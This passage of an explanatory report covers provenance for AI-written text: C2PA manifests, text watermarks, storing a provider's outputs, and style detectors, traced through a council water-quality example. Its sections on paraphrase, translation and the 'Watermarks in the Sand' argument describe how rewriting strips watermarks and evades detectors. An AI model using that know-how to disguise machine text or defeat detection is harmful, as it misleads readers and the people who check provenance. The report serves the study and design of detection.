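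Young and colleagues favour pairing a watermark with a manifest made in a secure environment, which they consider a way to reach high-confidence results. They don't think fingerprints can do that, because of their limits and the cost of searching at scale, but still find them useful for manual investigations. The pairing also requires coordination, because there is no central repository and the reader's tool must be set up to look for the right watermark and query the right service.

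Text makes each part of this harder. The watermark has to hold a whole identifier, whereas signalling "AI wrote this" needs only a single yes or no. Distinguishing a billion manifests takes about 30 bits, since 2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion. The council's 150-token paragraph therefore has five tokens for each bit, with none to spare for correcting errors. A photograph can repeat the same 30 bits across millions of pixels. Young and colleagues add that text watermarks are harder to detect in short passages, even those nobody has paraphrased.

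Fingerprints are more promising for text that people copy without rewriting, and *c2pa-structured-text* lists a companion package for fingerprinting text. A fingerprint that ignored spacing and punctuation could recover the briefing's manifest after an email program had changed the line breaks. It would hardly help with the summary, which has its own wording. It could also produce false matches, because reports on the water in two neighbouring towns may share many sentences. C2PA therefore calls for a person to check matches made by fingerprint. For text, this means reading two documents side by side, which takes longer than glancing at a photograph's thumbnail.

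Even a correct match retrieves only the manifest for the text as it was when signed. The resident would learn the origin of the summary but not the origin of the employee's two sentences.

### The privacy objection

A manifest can record when and where somebody made a file and which device or program they used. This could endanger a photographer working under a hostile government. For text from agents, the manifest's ingredients can also include the prompt. If the council's prompt quoted a resident's complaint or a confidential memo, an accurate manifest for the water paragraph might make that text public.

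Repositories add to the privacy risk. C2PA acknowledges that a lookup can return an earlier manifest containing information the creator later removed. A reader who submits a text for checking also reveals to the service what they are reading.

C2PA responds that people should stay in control. Using the standard is voluntary, and creators can redact certain assertions, though the new manifest records that something was removed. C2PA recommends that repositories let creators remove entries, that tools ask readers before sending a query, and that the reader's own device compute the soft binding where possible so the content doesn't have to leave it. The specification treats removing an actions assertion, which can contain the code for AI origin, as a validation failure, so a creator can redact a picture's location but not the record that a model made it.

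This answers the objection fairly well when the only aim is to show AI involvement, which requires no personal details. It works less well for a full chain, because a resident would need the list of tools, prompts and source documents to trace the water paragraph, and that list is the part the council and its suppliers have most reason to redact.

Some of C2PA's concessions to privacy have weakened its security. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, location data is unprotected because C2PA lets people remove it later, and checks for revoked certificates are optional because of a privacy concern. An online check can reveal to the certificate authority whose signatures a reader is looking at. They propose that the reader's software download the full list of revoked certificates instead, which doesn't reveal this. C2PA forbids these lists in its specification, arguing that downloading one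 from every authority takes too long.

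## Text watermarks and how much of them survives rewriting

A text watermark lies in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting, which usually removes a manifest. Rewriting weakens the watermark, and in the water-quality chain a summariser, an employee and a translation system each rewrite some or all of the text.

### The green list

Much of the research builds on the green-list method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) treats it as the representative way to watermark text as a model writes it.

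A language model scores every token in its vocabulary before it writes one, and software turns the scores into probabilities. A green-list watermark adjusts the scores before that conversion. The software uses a secret key and the preceding token, or the last few, to seed a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed boost to the score of every green token. The split changes with the preceding tokens, so "elevated" may be green in one sentence and red in the next, and readers don't see particular words appearing unusually often.

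The boost has the most effect when more than one word is likely. Suppose "high" and "elevated" each have a probability of 50 per cent and only "elevated" is green. A boost of 2 multiplies the odds of "elevated" by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 88 per cent. But if a red word has a probability of 99.9 per cent, the same boost raises the combined probability of all the alternatives from 0.1 to at most 0.7 per cent, so the red word still appears almost every time.

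To check a text, the detector needs the key and the method of splitting text into tokens, but not the model. It recreates the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. In a text by someone who doesn't know the key, each token has a probability γ of being green, where γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. A text of T tokens should then contain about γT green ones. If the detector counts g of them, its score is:

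z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The score, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the count expected by chance. If tokens behaved like independent coin tosses, a threshold of z = 4 would wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 32,000.

### Tournament sampling, and text with little room for a mark

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, changes how the software draws a token from the model's probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. In a simplified version, the software draws eight candidates for the next token, and a likely word can come up several times. The key and the last few tokens determine whether each word scores 0 or 1 in each of three knockout rounds. The candidates compete in pairs, the higher score wins, and the software breaks ties at random. The winner of the last round goes into the text. A detector with the key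 recomputes the scores and checks whether the chosen words score higher than chance would predict.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of this method. The watermark changes only the source of randomness, so it doesn't push Claude towards words it would not otherwise have considered. Google DeepMind tested the effect on quality by watermarking some of its Gemini model's responses, and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

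If the model is nearly certain of the next word, all eight candidates are the same and the tournament can't affect which word is chosen. Anthropic's example is a sentence that names Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can follow. The water briefing has many such places, such as units, readings, legal limits and the names of treatment works. Code also tends to carry less of a mark than prose, since one wrong symbol can break a program.

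Agents generally run on language models trained to follow instructions, and that training tends to make a model's wording more predictable. In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) hid a 24-bit message in passages of 127 tokens. They recovered the whole message every time from a raw version of the small model Llama 3.2, but in only 61.6 per cent of passages from the instruction-trained version. With 200-token passages, recovery from the instruction-trained version rose to 90.6 per cent.

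Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts because chance variation averages out slowly. Te Lintelo and colleagues detected about 92 per cent of watermarked texts at 300 tokens but only about half at 100. The council's paragraph, at 150 tokens, is closer to the shorter length.

### Which providers mark their text

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced their own text watermarks in response to the EU's AI Act.

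Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that now watermark their text, including several released before the EU duty began in August. The watermark may be unreliable on six older models if a developer changes certain settings. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has found no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. The text is also marked when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

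OpenAI took a narrower approach. On 5 October it announced textGrain, a watermark for text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in the EU (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). Developers who build on OpenAI's models through its API, the connection for outside software, can opt in anywhere in the world, as Southern (2026) also reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. The water briefing's drafting agent would therefore produce watermarked text automatically if it ran on Claude, but someone would have to turn the watermark on if it used an OpenAI model through the API.

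An operator that runs a model on its own computers can leave out the watermark. Te Lintelo and colleagues point out that the green list and similar methods work only while the model's owner controls the software that picks the tokens. Their method instead trains the pattern into the model itself, so an owner could still recognise text from a stolen copy.

Checking text for a watermark is harder than adding one. Anthropic's key can't show whether text came from Gemini or ChatGPT, so someone who doesn't know where a suspicious paragraph came from would have to ask each provider. Anthropic currently gives access to its detector to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational bodies and EU civil society groups, and to some companies that must check their own output. OpenAI is starting with researchers, according to *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which describes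 text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The news site in the water-quality chain could apply to Anthropic as a media organisation, but a resident of the town would have to wait until access widens.

### The watermark on the water briefing

Suppose the drafting agent uses a green-list watermark with half the vocabulary on the list (γ = 0.5), and 70 per cent of its tokens are green. The 600-token briefing then has 420 green tokens, where chance would produce about 300. The standard deviation is 12.2, so z is 9.8, far above a threshold of 4.

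With these settings the formula reduces to z = 0.4√T for an untouched text. If only a share s of the surplus of green tokens survives a rewrite, the score becomes:

z = 0.4 · s · √T

The summarising agent cuts the briefing to 150 tokens. If it copies a few phrases and rewords the rest, so that a tenth of the pattern survives, the summary has about 78 green tokens, compared with 75 expected by chance. Its z-score is 0.5, and plenty of human-written text scores higher.

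A longer text can make up for a weaker pattern, but only at a steep price. Setting z to 4 gives the length at which an average text just reaches the threshold:

T = 100 / s²

| Share of the pattern that survives | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|
| All of it | 100 |
| Half | 400 |
| A quarter | 1,600 |
| A tenth | 10,000 |

If half as much of the watermark pattern survives rewriting, detecting it takes four times as much text. If only a tenth survives, the council would need about 7,500 words of summary to detect the drafting agent's mark, and about half of summaries that long would still fall below the detection threshold by chance.

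If the summarising agent also has a watermark, someone with the right detector can see that an AI system produced the paragraph. The summarising agent chose nearly all the words, so its mark is at full strength and scores 4.9 at 150 tokens. The drafting agent, which chose the facts, remains undetected, and the summarising agent's mark doesn't show that the draft had a watermark too.

The employee then rewrites two of the six sentences, which removes about a third of the pattern and lowers the summariser's score from 4.9 to 3.3. This is still suspicious but below the threshold. A detector that examined only the four untouched sentences, about 100 tokens, would get 4.0, but searching many parts of a text for the highest score also raises the risk of a false alarm. The news site then translates the text, replacing every word.

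| Version | Tokens | Drafting agent's mark (z) | Summarising agent's mark (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 600 | 9.8 | – |
| Summary | 150 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| After the employee's edits | 150 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Translation | About 150 | About 0 | About 0 |

If the translation system also adds a watermark, the last version would score about 4.9 for this third mark. Readers of the news site could then learn that AI was involved, but they would get the same result if the council's chemist had written the original.

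Two agents that run on the same vendor's model would normally share a watermark key. A detector would then combine the drafting agent's faint trace and the summarising agent's strong mark into one score that points to the vendor. Anthropic states that its watermark contains nothing about users, organisations or conversations, so telling the two agents apart would require either the vendor's logs or a separate watermark for each agent.

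### Light edits

OpenAI's own tests come closest to measuring how well a text watermark survives rewriting in a widely used product. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector, with a target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, caught about 80 per cent of unedited 200-token passages. It caught 17 per cent after a quarter of the words were changed. The EU's marking rules also use 200 tokens as a threshold.

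Under the green-list method, editing can weaken a watermark by more than the share of words changed, which may explain the fall from 80 to 17 per cent. Each token helps to seed the lists for the tokens just after it, so changing it disrupts their pattern too. If the seed comes from one preceding token and somebody changes a quarter of the tokens at random, a token keeps its pattern only when both it and its predecessor survive. The probability of that is 0.75², or 56 per cent. If the seed comes from four preceding tokens, the probability is 0.75⁵, or 24 per cent. In the worked example, the z-score of a 200-token passage would drop from 5.7 to 3.2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. OpenAI's system may work differently, but any method that seeds from earlier words has some version of this problem.

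The employee's edit damages the watermark less than OpenAI's test does, even though it changes more of the text. Rewriting two whole sentences disrupts the pattern in those sentences and in the first few tokens after them, but leaves the rest intact. Office editing often includes both sorts of change, such as a new opening paragraph and a softened adjective elsewhere.

A multi-bit watermark, which carries a message such as a user or session identifier, is more fragile. Janas and colleagues use a secret codebook to expand a short message into a much longer string of bits, then write one bit of that string into each token. The detector reads the string, which edits may have damaged, and looks for the closest entry in the codebook. This method recovered a 20-bit message from 99.8 per cent of unedited 200-token texts.

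They then changed 10 per cent of the tokens in four ways: deleting words, inserting random words, substituting synonyms, and having a model paraphrase one stretch of the text. Insertions were particularly harmful, and the method recovered the correct message from just under 60 per cent of those texts. It did better with deletions and the local paraphrase. A simpler version that compares bits position by position failed easily, because one missing word shifts every later bit out of place.

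Even a verbatim copy can cause this kind of shift. The detector has to split the text into tokens again, and it may split it in different places than the model did. Janas and colleagues cite a measurement in which this happened at least once in about a third of 200-token texts. The mismatch has little effect on methods that count green tokens, but it can make methods that rely on exact positions fail.

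These results make the 30-bit manifest identifier for the council's paragraph look less hopeless than the figure of five tokens per bit alone suggested. Janas and colleagues fitted 24 bits into 127 tokens, about the same density, and usually recovered all 24 on raw models. The identifier would still have to survive the employee's edits, which change a third of the wording rather than a tenth.

### Paraphrase

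*AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest of the recent comparisons. Small models wrote watermarked continuations of 500 samples from each of two collections, one of web pages and one of texts about books. Four paraphrasing systems then rewrote the continuations. Pegasus and Parrot rewrite one sentence at a time, while DIPPER and GPT-3.5 rework whole passages and often split or merge sentences.

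The table gives the percentage of watermarked web-page continuations that each method detected while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of human text. OPT-1.3B wrote the continuations.

| Watermark | Untouched | Pegasus | Parrot | DIPPER | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| SynthID | 100.0 | 36.8 | 43.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| SemStamp | 84.2 | 47.1 | 53.4 | 14.7 | 12.7 |
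| PMark | 94.8 | 78.6 | 88.6 | 28.6 | 26.4 |
| AliMark | 99.2 | 69.6 | 83.6 | 37.0 | 36.0 |

The first two rows cover watermarks in individual words. After any of the four paraphrasers, the green-list detector did no better than guessing. SynthID kept part of its signal when the paraphraser worked sentence by sentence and lost nearly all of it otherwise. OPT-1.3B is a small model from 2022, and Google and Anthropic may run better detectors on longer texts, so the exact percentages don't transfer to Gemini or Claude. Still, both companies use the SynthID approach, and OpenAI's figures for much lighter changes also show a steep loss.

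The other three rows cover sentence-level watermarks, which put the pattern in the meaning of whole sentences. With AliMark, the model drafts 64 candidates for each sentence. A second model converts every candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a secret rule reduces those numbers to eight bits. The software keeps the candidate whose bits best match the next eight bits of a secret sequence. A paraphrase that preserves a sentence's meaning should preserve most of its bits.

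Some earlier designs, including SemStamp, tied the pattern in each sentence to the sentence before it, so a paraphraser that split one sentence in two also broke the link to the next. AliMark's detector instead tries to align the whole text with the secret sequence, allowing for missing, merged or split sentences. With a looser false-alarm limit of 5 per cent, it still detected 66.6 per cent of the book texts after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them, compared with 22 per cent for SemStamp.

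This robustness depends on generating many candidates. When Li and colleagues reduced the number from 64 to eight, that 66.6 per cent fell to 29.6. A sentence-level watermark also works only if the model can vary what the text says. In a briefing on water quality, 64 accurate versions of "the spring samples contained no detectable lead" would all mean the same thing and so give much the same bits. To fit the secret sequence, the model would have to pick a different fact or reorder the facts, which is a big change to make just to carry a watermark. Li and colleagues found that marked and unmarked text were about equally predictable to a larger model, but that test doesn't show whether the facts were the ones a careful writer would have chosen.

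te Lintelo and colleagues got a milder result from a watermark in the model itself. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many internal sub-networks, or experts. They trained three experts to favour a secret green list. The detector runs the suspect text through the marked model to see where those experts were active, then counts the green tokens that follow.

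In their paraphrase test, another company's model rewrote 1,000 watermarked texts. Detection fell from 95.3 to 34.9 per cent for OLMoE and from 91.6 to 57.0 per cent for DeepSeek. They set the detection thresholds for about 1 per cent false alarms, and the detector flagged at most 1.1 per cent of unmarked texts rewritten by the same paraphraser. Their watermark may survive better than the original method partly because its green list is fixed. A green word that remains after paraphrasing is still green, whereas under the original method it may turn red because the word before it has changed.

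In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) mark text by adding a small fixed push to a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token, as it writes. To check a text, they run it through the same model and look for traces of that push. They could tell apart two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, each given a different push, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed texts and false alarms) of 99.1 out of 100. After DIPPER rewrote the text, the activation signature survived better than the green-list watermark, particularly in open-ended writing.

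Only someone with access to the model's internals can run that check, which in practice means the vendor for a commercial model. The detector also made somewhat more mistakes when Ardoin and colleagues paraphrased the human texts too, because paraphrased human writing looked more like the model's own. This second weakness matters for mixed chains.

### Summaries, translations and repeated rewriting

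Summarising and translation do the most damage in the water-quality chain, but they are tested less often than paraphrasing. *WeaveMark* (2026), one of the few papers to test both, hides a 16-bit message in 200 tokens and spreads each bit widely through the text. The tests included summaries at 70, 50 and 30 per cent of the original length, and translation into another language and back. Both did far more damage than cutting a text short or pasting it into other text.

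Translation into another language and back was the hardest test. WeaveMark recovered the full 16-bit message from 36.6 per cent of the texts, and the best competing method from 4.0 per cent. A yes-or-no detector might do better, since it only has to detect that some mark is present. But the test was also lenient, because translating the text back could restore many of the original words. The news site's readers get the paragraph in a language the council never used, so a detector for word patterns has almost nothing to compare except names and numbers, which carry little of the mark.

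Diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a text in any order instead of strictly from left to right, have the same weakness. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adapts the green list to them and reports that both paraphrasing the text and translating it into Chinese and back made the mark harder to detect. Longer texts recovered some of the signal, as expected from the √T in the formula. Summarizing removes this advantage of length, because it shortens the text as well as weakening the pattern. The council's paragraph has a quarter of the briefing's tokens, which would halve the score even if the agent had copied every word.

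A chain can also contain several rewrites in a row. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tests this case on passages of 300 to 1,500 tokens, with up to eight successive paraphrases. The detector receives one version but no information about how many rewrites came before it, and anyone checking the council's website lacks that information too.

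If each rewrite kept half of the remaining pattern, an eighth would be left after three rewrites, and detection in the worked example would take 6,400 tokens. The loss could be slower in practice, because names and set phrases that one paraphraser keeps are likely to be kept by the next. But those parts of the text carry little of the watermark, since the model had few words to choose from there.

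A summary's writer is much easier to recognise than the original text's author. Ardoin and colleagues had models summarise 8,192 BBC news articles in one or two sentences, without a watermark, and then tested whether each model's activations could be used to separate its own summaries from those by BBC journalists. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a randomly chosen summary of its own scored higher than a randomly chosen human one 99 per cent of the time, even when the test left out the original article. The summarising agent's vendor might therefore recognise the council's 150-token paragraph, at least before the employee's edits, but the method would not trace it to the drafting agent.

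### Whether any watermark can survive every rewrite

Better engineering has raised the survival rates, but Hanlin Zhang and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that the rates cannot reach 100 per cent if the person rewriting the text is determined enough.

In their argument, someone starts with a marked text and makes a long series of small random changes, keeping only those that don't lower its quality. After enough changes, the text is close to a random pick from all the equally good responses to the same request, regardless of where it started. A random pick is very unlikely to carry the mark, because if a large share of good responses carried it, the detector would also flag a large share of the good responses that people write. The final text is therefore as good as the original and almost certainly unmarked.

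The conclusion depends on four assumptions. The person must be able to judge a response's quality, which is easier than writing a good response, and to make changes that often preserve that quality. A series of such changes must be able to turn any good response into nearly any other. There must also be many good responses, which is true of an essay on rivers but less true of a table of lead readings. However, having only a few good responses does little to protect a watermark, because it also leaves little room for one.

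The argument covers only quality, and a rewrite can preserve a text's quality while changing its meaning. Rewriting might gradually turn an essay on the Thames into an equally good essay on the Severn. A rewriter who must keep every fact has fewer possible texts to move between, and sentence-level watermarks are designed to exploit this by putting the mark in what the rewriter has to keep. The AliMark results suggest that this helps a good deal, but the rewriter can still order, group and divide the same facts differently.

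Defenders of watermarking can reply that ordinary handoffs are much milder than this. Nobody in the water-quality chain is trying to remove a watermark or making hundreds of changes to arrive at a random one of all possible briefings. Anthropic expects that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely". That seems right for copying, forwarding and modest editing of long texts, and these handoffs are a large part of office work.

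The reply is weaker for summaries and translations, which are also ordinary handoffs. A single one replaces most or all of the wording, with no ill intent. Janas and colleagues left heavy rewriting out of their tests partly because it is close to writing a new text with the same purpose, and anyone who can do that could have produced an unmarked text from the start. That limit is sensible for a study of deliberate attacks, but heavy rewriting is routine when text passes through an office, and what matters there is where the rewritten facts came from.

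Anthropic suggests that it is arguable whether text still counts as AI-generated after a complete rewrite. That may be fair if a person rethought every sentence, but not if a second model did the rewriting.

### False alarms, and human text that gains a mark

Watermark detectors have an advantage over tools that judge style. Goedecke argues on his blog that a person is far more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce a watermark. A writer without the key can match the pattern only by luck, and the provider can make these matches as rare as it likes by raising the detection threshold, although the detector then misses more watermarked texts.

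Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 readers' letters of 200 tokens each, and ChatGPT wrote 100 of them with its watermark on. At the rates OpenAI has published, the detector would catch 80 of those and wrongly flag nine of the other 900, so about one flag in ten would be wrong. If the senders had changed a quarter of the words in the ChatGPT letters, the detector would catch 17 and still wrongly flag nine, so about a third of the flags would be wrong. An editor who saw only the word "detected" could not tell these two cases apart.

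The stated false-alarm rate also depends on the text the developers used to set it. te Lintelo and colleagues first set their threshold to flag about 1 per cent of the original, unmarked model's text. The same threshold flagged 4.7 per cent of human text in one case and 2.9 per cent in the other. They fixed this by setting a threshold on each of four kinds of text without the watermark, including human writing and the output of other models, and using the strictest. Even then, the detector flagged about 5 per cent of unwatermarked text from a model that always picks the most likely next token. A provider that reports one false-alarm rate should therefore also report what text it tested. Most of these studies used web pages and question-and-answer posts, which are quite unlike council minutes and boilerplate legal notices.

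Somebody could also forge a mark to make a human text look like AI output, or to falsely attribute a text to a particular company. A study for the European Commission (2026) includes how hard a mark is to learn and forge among its tests of reliability. Forgery is often unnecessary, because anyone can ask a watermarked model to rework a text that a person wrote.

People often give human writing an AI watermark without meaning to. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned communications teams that using Claude to clean up, translate or format a press release written by a person could give it an AI mark. The risk varies a lot by task. When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the person's, and there are usually too few corrections for the watermark to register. When it translates, it chooses every word, so the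 translation carries the full watermark even if a person wrote the source. A request to "tidy this up" could fall anywhere between the two.

Claude's mark therefore shows at most that Claude probably processed the text at some point, and Anthropic warns that the underlying ideas, text or data may come from elsewhere. Suppose a resident of the water-quality town writes to the council in Polish about brown tap water and has Claude translate the letter. The translation would score as high as a complaint Claude had invented from a one-line prompt. A council officer who used the detector to screen out AI-written complaints would turn away a resident who needed a translator. The same detector would pass the council's own paragraph as unmarked, because it scored 3.3 after the employee's edits.

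## Stored records and style detectors

A vendor that keeps copies of its model's output can recognise that text without a watermark. Anyone outside the company has to judge by the writing itself.

### Searching a provider's own outputs

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a provider store everything its model writes and let people check texts against the store. The researchers had built DIPPER, the paraphraser that later studies use against watermarks, and wanted a detection method that could withstand it.

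The provider saves each output, and a program called an encoder turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When somebody submits a questioned text, the encoder converts that too. The software then compares it with every stored text and keeps the highest score:

score = maxᵢ (q · yᵢ) / (|q| |yᵢ|)

Here q is the list for the questioned text and yᵢ is the list for stored text i. An exact copy scores 1. If the best score is above a threshold, the service reports that its model wrote the text. With a lower threshold, the service finds more of the heavily reworded copies, but it also matches more text that people wrote on the same subject.

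Krishna and colleagues found that searching for shared words worked better than comparing meanings. They used BM25, an older search method that gives rare words more weight. In a search of 9,000 stored answers, BM25 matched 95.2 per cent of heavily paraphrased answers from the model GPT-2, and the meaning-based search matched 75.4 per cent. A green-list watermark survived in only 55.8 per cent of the paraphrases. Even a thorough paraphrase seems to keep names and technical terms. The water briefing is full of these, and they carry the least of a watermark.

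The software scores BM25's best match as twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts. The employee left about 100 of the summary's 150 tokens unchanged, so the council's paragraph scores at least 200/300, or 0.67, against the stored summary. It could score at most 300/750, or 0.4, against the 600-token briefing, even if every word came from the briefing. The drafting agent's vendor would therefore need a lower threshold for short texts, which would produce more false matches.

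In the largest test, BM25 searched 15 million stored texts. It found 97.3 per cent of paraphrased passages based on old books and 80.4 per cent of those based on Wikipedia, while wrongly matching 1 per cent of human writing. That test dates from 2023 and used a much weaker model than today's. *SEFD* (2024), which ran a similar test that included GPT-4o-mini, reports that text stays highly similar to the original after another model paraphrases it, but that good results require a very large store.

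*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) found that a search of stored records worked well after one paraphrase, but that five in a row cut its accuracy to nearly 50 per cent. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), points out that this result is ambiguous, because the search may have missed texts that kept their meaning, or the paraphrasing may have changed the meaning.

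### False matches

A human-written text is more likely to resemble something in a larger store. If a threshold wrongly matches 1 per cent of human texts against 15 million entries, and every comparison carries the same independent risk, it would wrongly match 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) against 1.5 billion. A service that answers five million requests a day would have a store that size in ten months.

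The real figure should be lower, because most stored texts have nothing to do with the town's water. A provider can also raise the threshold, but it will then miss more paraphrases. When Krishna and colleagues held false matches at 1 per cent and increased the store from one million to 15 million texts, detection of the Wikipedia passages fell from 90.0 to 80.4 per cent. They suggest searching only texts stored during the period when somebody could have generated the passage, which for the council's paragraph might be the month before it went online.

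Some human text is in the store because a model repeated it. Models can recite famous passages such as the Gettysburg Address, so Krishna and colleagues recommend searching the training data as well. Proofreading is a more common problem. If an employee asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in a report, the whole corrected report goes into the store, and a later search returns a nearly perfect match.

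### What the provider has to keep

Each provider can search only its own stored outputs. If OpenAI finds no match for a paragraph, it could still have come from Claude or from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without sending its output to a central log.

Storage is cheap. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a month of ChatGPT's output would take up five terabytes, about as much as a portable hard disk holds. Privacy is the bigger problem, because the store contains what the model wrote for everyone, including summaries of medical letters and confidential memos. Even a service that only answers yes or no can leak information, since somebody could submit a guess at a memo's wording and learn whether the model had produced it. Krishna and colleagues would limit the number of searches and open the service only to trusted users, such as teachers, so a resident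 of the town would have to find a trusted user willing to ask.

They also argue that detection could justify overriding some deletion requests under EU data protection law. The European Commission's code of practice instead makes logging optional and lets users control what a provider logs and for how long. That seems the better default for private conversations, but records may be gone when somebody needs them. The origin of the invented football match in the West Midlands Police report emerged after almost three months, when a log kept for 30 days would already have been deleted.

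A provider can avoid storing readable text by keeping hashes of it instead. The system in *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) logs the model's identity and settings for every request, with hashes of the prompt, the response and the input files. Someone who has the text can check it against the log, which doesn't reveal the text to anyone else. But any edit to the text, even a changed comma, would break the match.

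The companies could still use hashes to confirm the handoff without showing each other the text. They would check that the hash of the briefing in the drafting agent's log matches the hash of the received file in the summarising agent's log.

### Judging by style

Style detectors work without stored records. Some are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. Others, such as Fast-DetectGPT, use a language model to measure how predictable the wording is compared with alternatives, because models tend to produce likelier words than people do.

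General-purpose models have recently caught up with specialised detectors. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a prompt and the text, caught 97 per cent of fully AI-written documents, as did the commercial detector Pangram 4.1. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the results do little to favour the company, since some of the general models also cost much less to run.

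The council's paragraph is a harder case because it has only about 110 words, while the test documents averaged 751, and a person wrote two of its six sentences. In a smaller sample where a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, the best models recognised the AI prose in only 77 to 81 per cent of cases.

Detectors can also do worse on ordinary web pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 105 articles from sites with a reputation for AI-written pages. Each did not flag about 30 per cent of the articles as AI-written, and the two disagreed on 19. Nobody confirmed that AI had written all 105, so people may have written some of the unflagged articles.

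### From human text to AI text in eight steps

*Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (Bsharat, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) covers the range between fully human and fully AI text. It starts with 15,722 human-written essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts. Models edited each document in eight rounds, each time working from the previous version and adding more sentences. Including the originals, this produced 279,794 versions, and the benchmark records which sentences and words a model had rewritten.

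The table shows results for two of the detectors. Fast-DetectGPT classifies whole documents, and its column gives the percentage of government reports it flagged. Google's Gemini 3 Flash classifies single sentences, and its columns give F1 scores out of 100.

| Version | Latest edit | Sentences edited so far | Fast-DetectGPT, reports flagged | Gemini, essays | Gemini, reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
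| 0 | None | 0% | 41.7% | – | – |
| 1 | Polish | 15% | 44.2% | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Paraphrase | 25% | 28.4% | 46.3 | 8.8 |
| 3 | Change of style | 40% | 32.5% | 71.5 | 19.6 |
| 4 | Compress | 50% | 19.1% | 53.6 | 7.1 |
| 5 | Expand | 60% | 20.1% | 70.9 | 37.7 |
| 6 | Change of style | 75% | 19.2% | 82.0 | 30.8 |
| 7 | Paraphrase | 90% | 10.5% | 63.3 | 33.3 |
| 8 | Polish | 100% | 18.9% | 57.9 | 30.5 |

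Fast-DetectGPT flagged over twice as many unedited human reports as fully AI-edited ones. Bsharat and colleagues say it detects early edits in reports and news, but it flagged version 1 barely more often than it falsely flagged the originals. Another document detector, RADAR, flagged 29 per cent of the original essays and 56 per cent of the final versions, but almost nothing in the other three kinds of text.

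The stage at which AI editing becomes detectable varies. Gemini recognised most of the edited sentences in essays by version 3, but did poorly on government reports until version 5, when the editing model expanded sentences, adding more of its own wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also improved sharply on reports at version 5.

All three did worse at version 4, when the editing model shortened sentences. In essays, Gemini missed 38 per cent of the edited sentences at version 3 and 59 per cent at version 4. When Bsharat and colleagues applied different edits to the same share of sentences, shortening was generally harder to detect than expanding. Summaries may be harder still, because they shorten a text far more than this benchmark does.

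Finding the exact stretches of AI text was also difficult. GigaCheck marks spans within a document. Its F1 score rose from 7.6 at version 1 to 66.7 at version 8 on essays, but only from 2.6 to 18.1 on reports. Training sentence detectors on the benchmark made their results steadier, though they still varied with the kind of text and edit.

Some of the early misses are arguably not mistakes. Desai and colleagues calculate that the lightest version changes a median of only 2 per cent of the words, and few readers would call such a document AI-written. The three language models also had little or no time to reason, and stronger ones have since come out. But the benchmark still shows why a detector's percentage is a poor guide to how much of a text AI wrote.

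### What a wrong flag costs

Some of a style detector's flags will be wrong, as with the newspaper that checked readers' letters for a watermark, and the share that are wrong depends on how many of the texts AI wrote. Suppose a council checks 1,000 letters, 100 of them written by AI, with a detector that catches 90 per cent of AI text and wrongly flags 2 per cent of human text. It would flag 90 of the AI letters and 18 of the 900 human ones, so 18 of its 108 flags, or one in six, would be wrong. If AI wrote only ten of the letters, the detector would flag nine of those and about 20 human ones, and more than two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

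At the error rates Desai and colleagues measured, the first batch would probably produce no wrong flags. But those rates apply to text that is wholly human or wholly AI, and to a strict reading of the detector's result. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays written before ChatGPT. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI", but false alarms rose considerably when "mixed" counted as AI too. For GPTZero, also accepting less confident results made false alarms about ten times as common.

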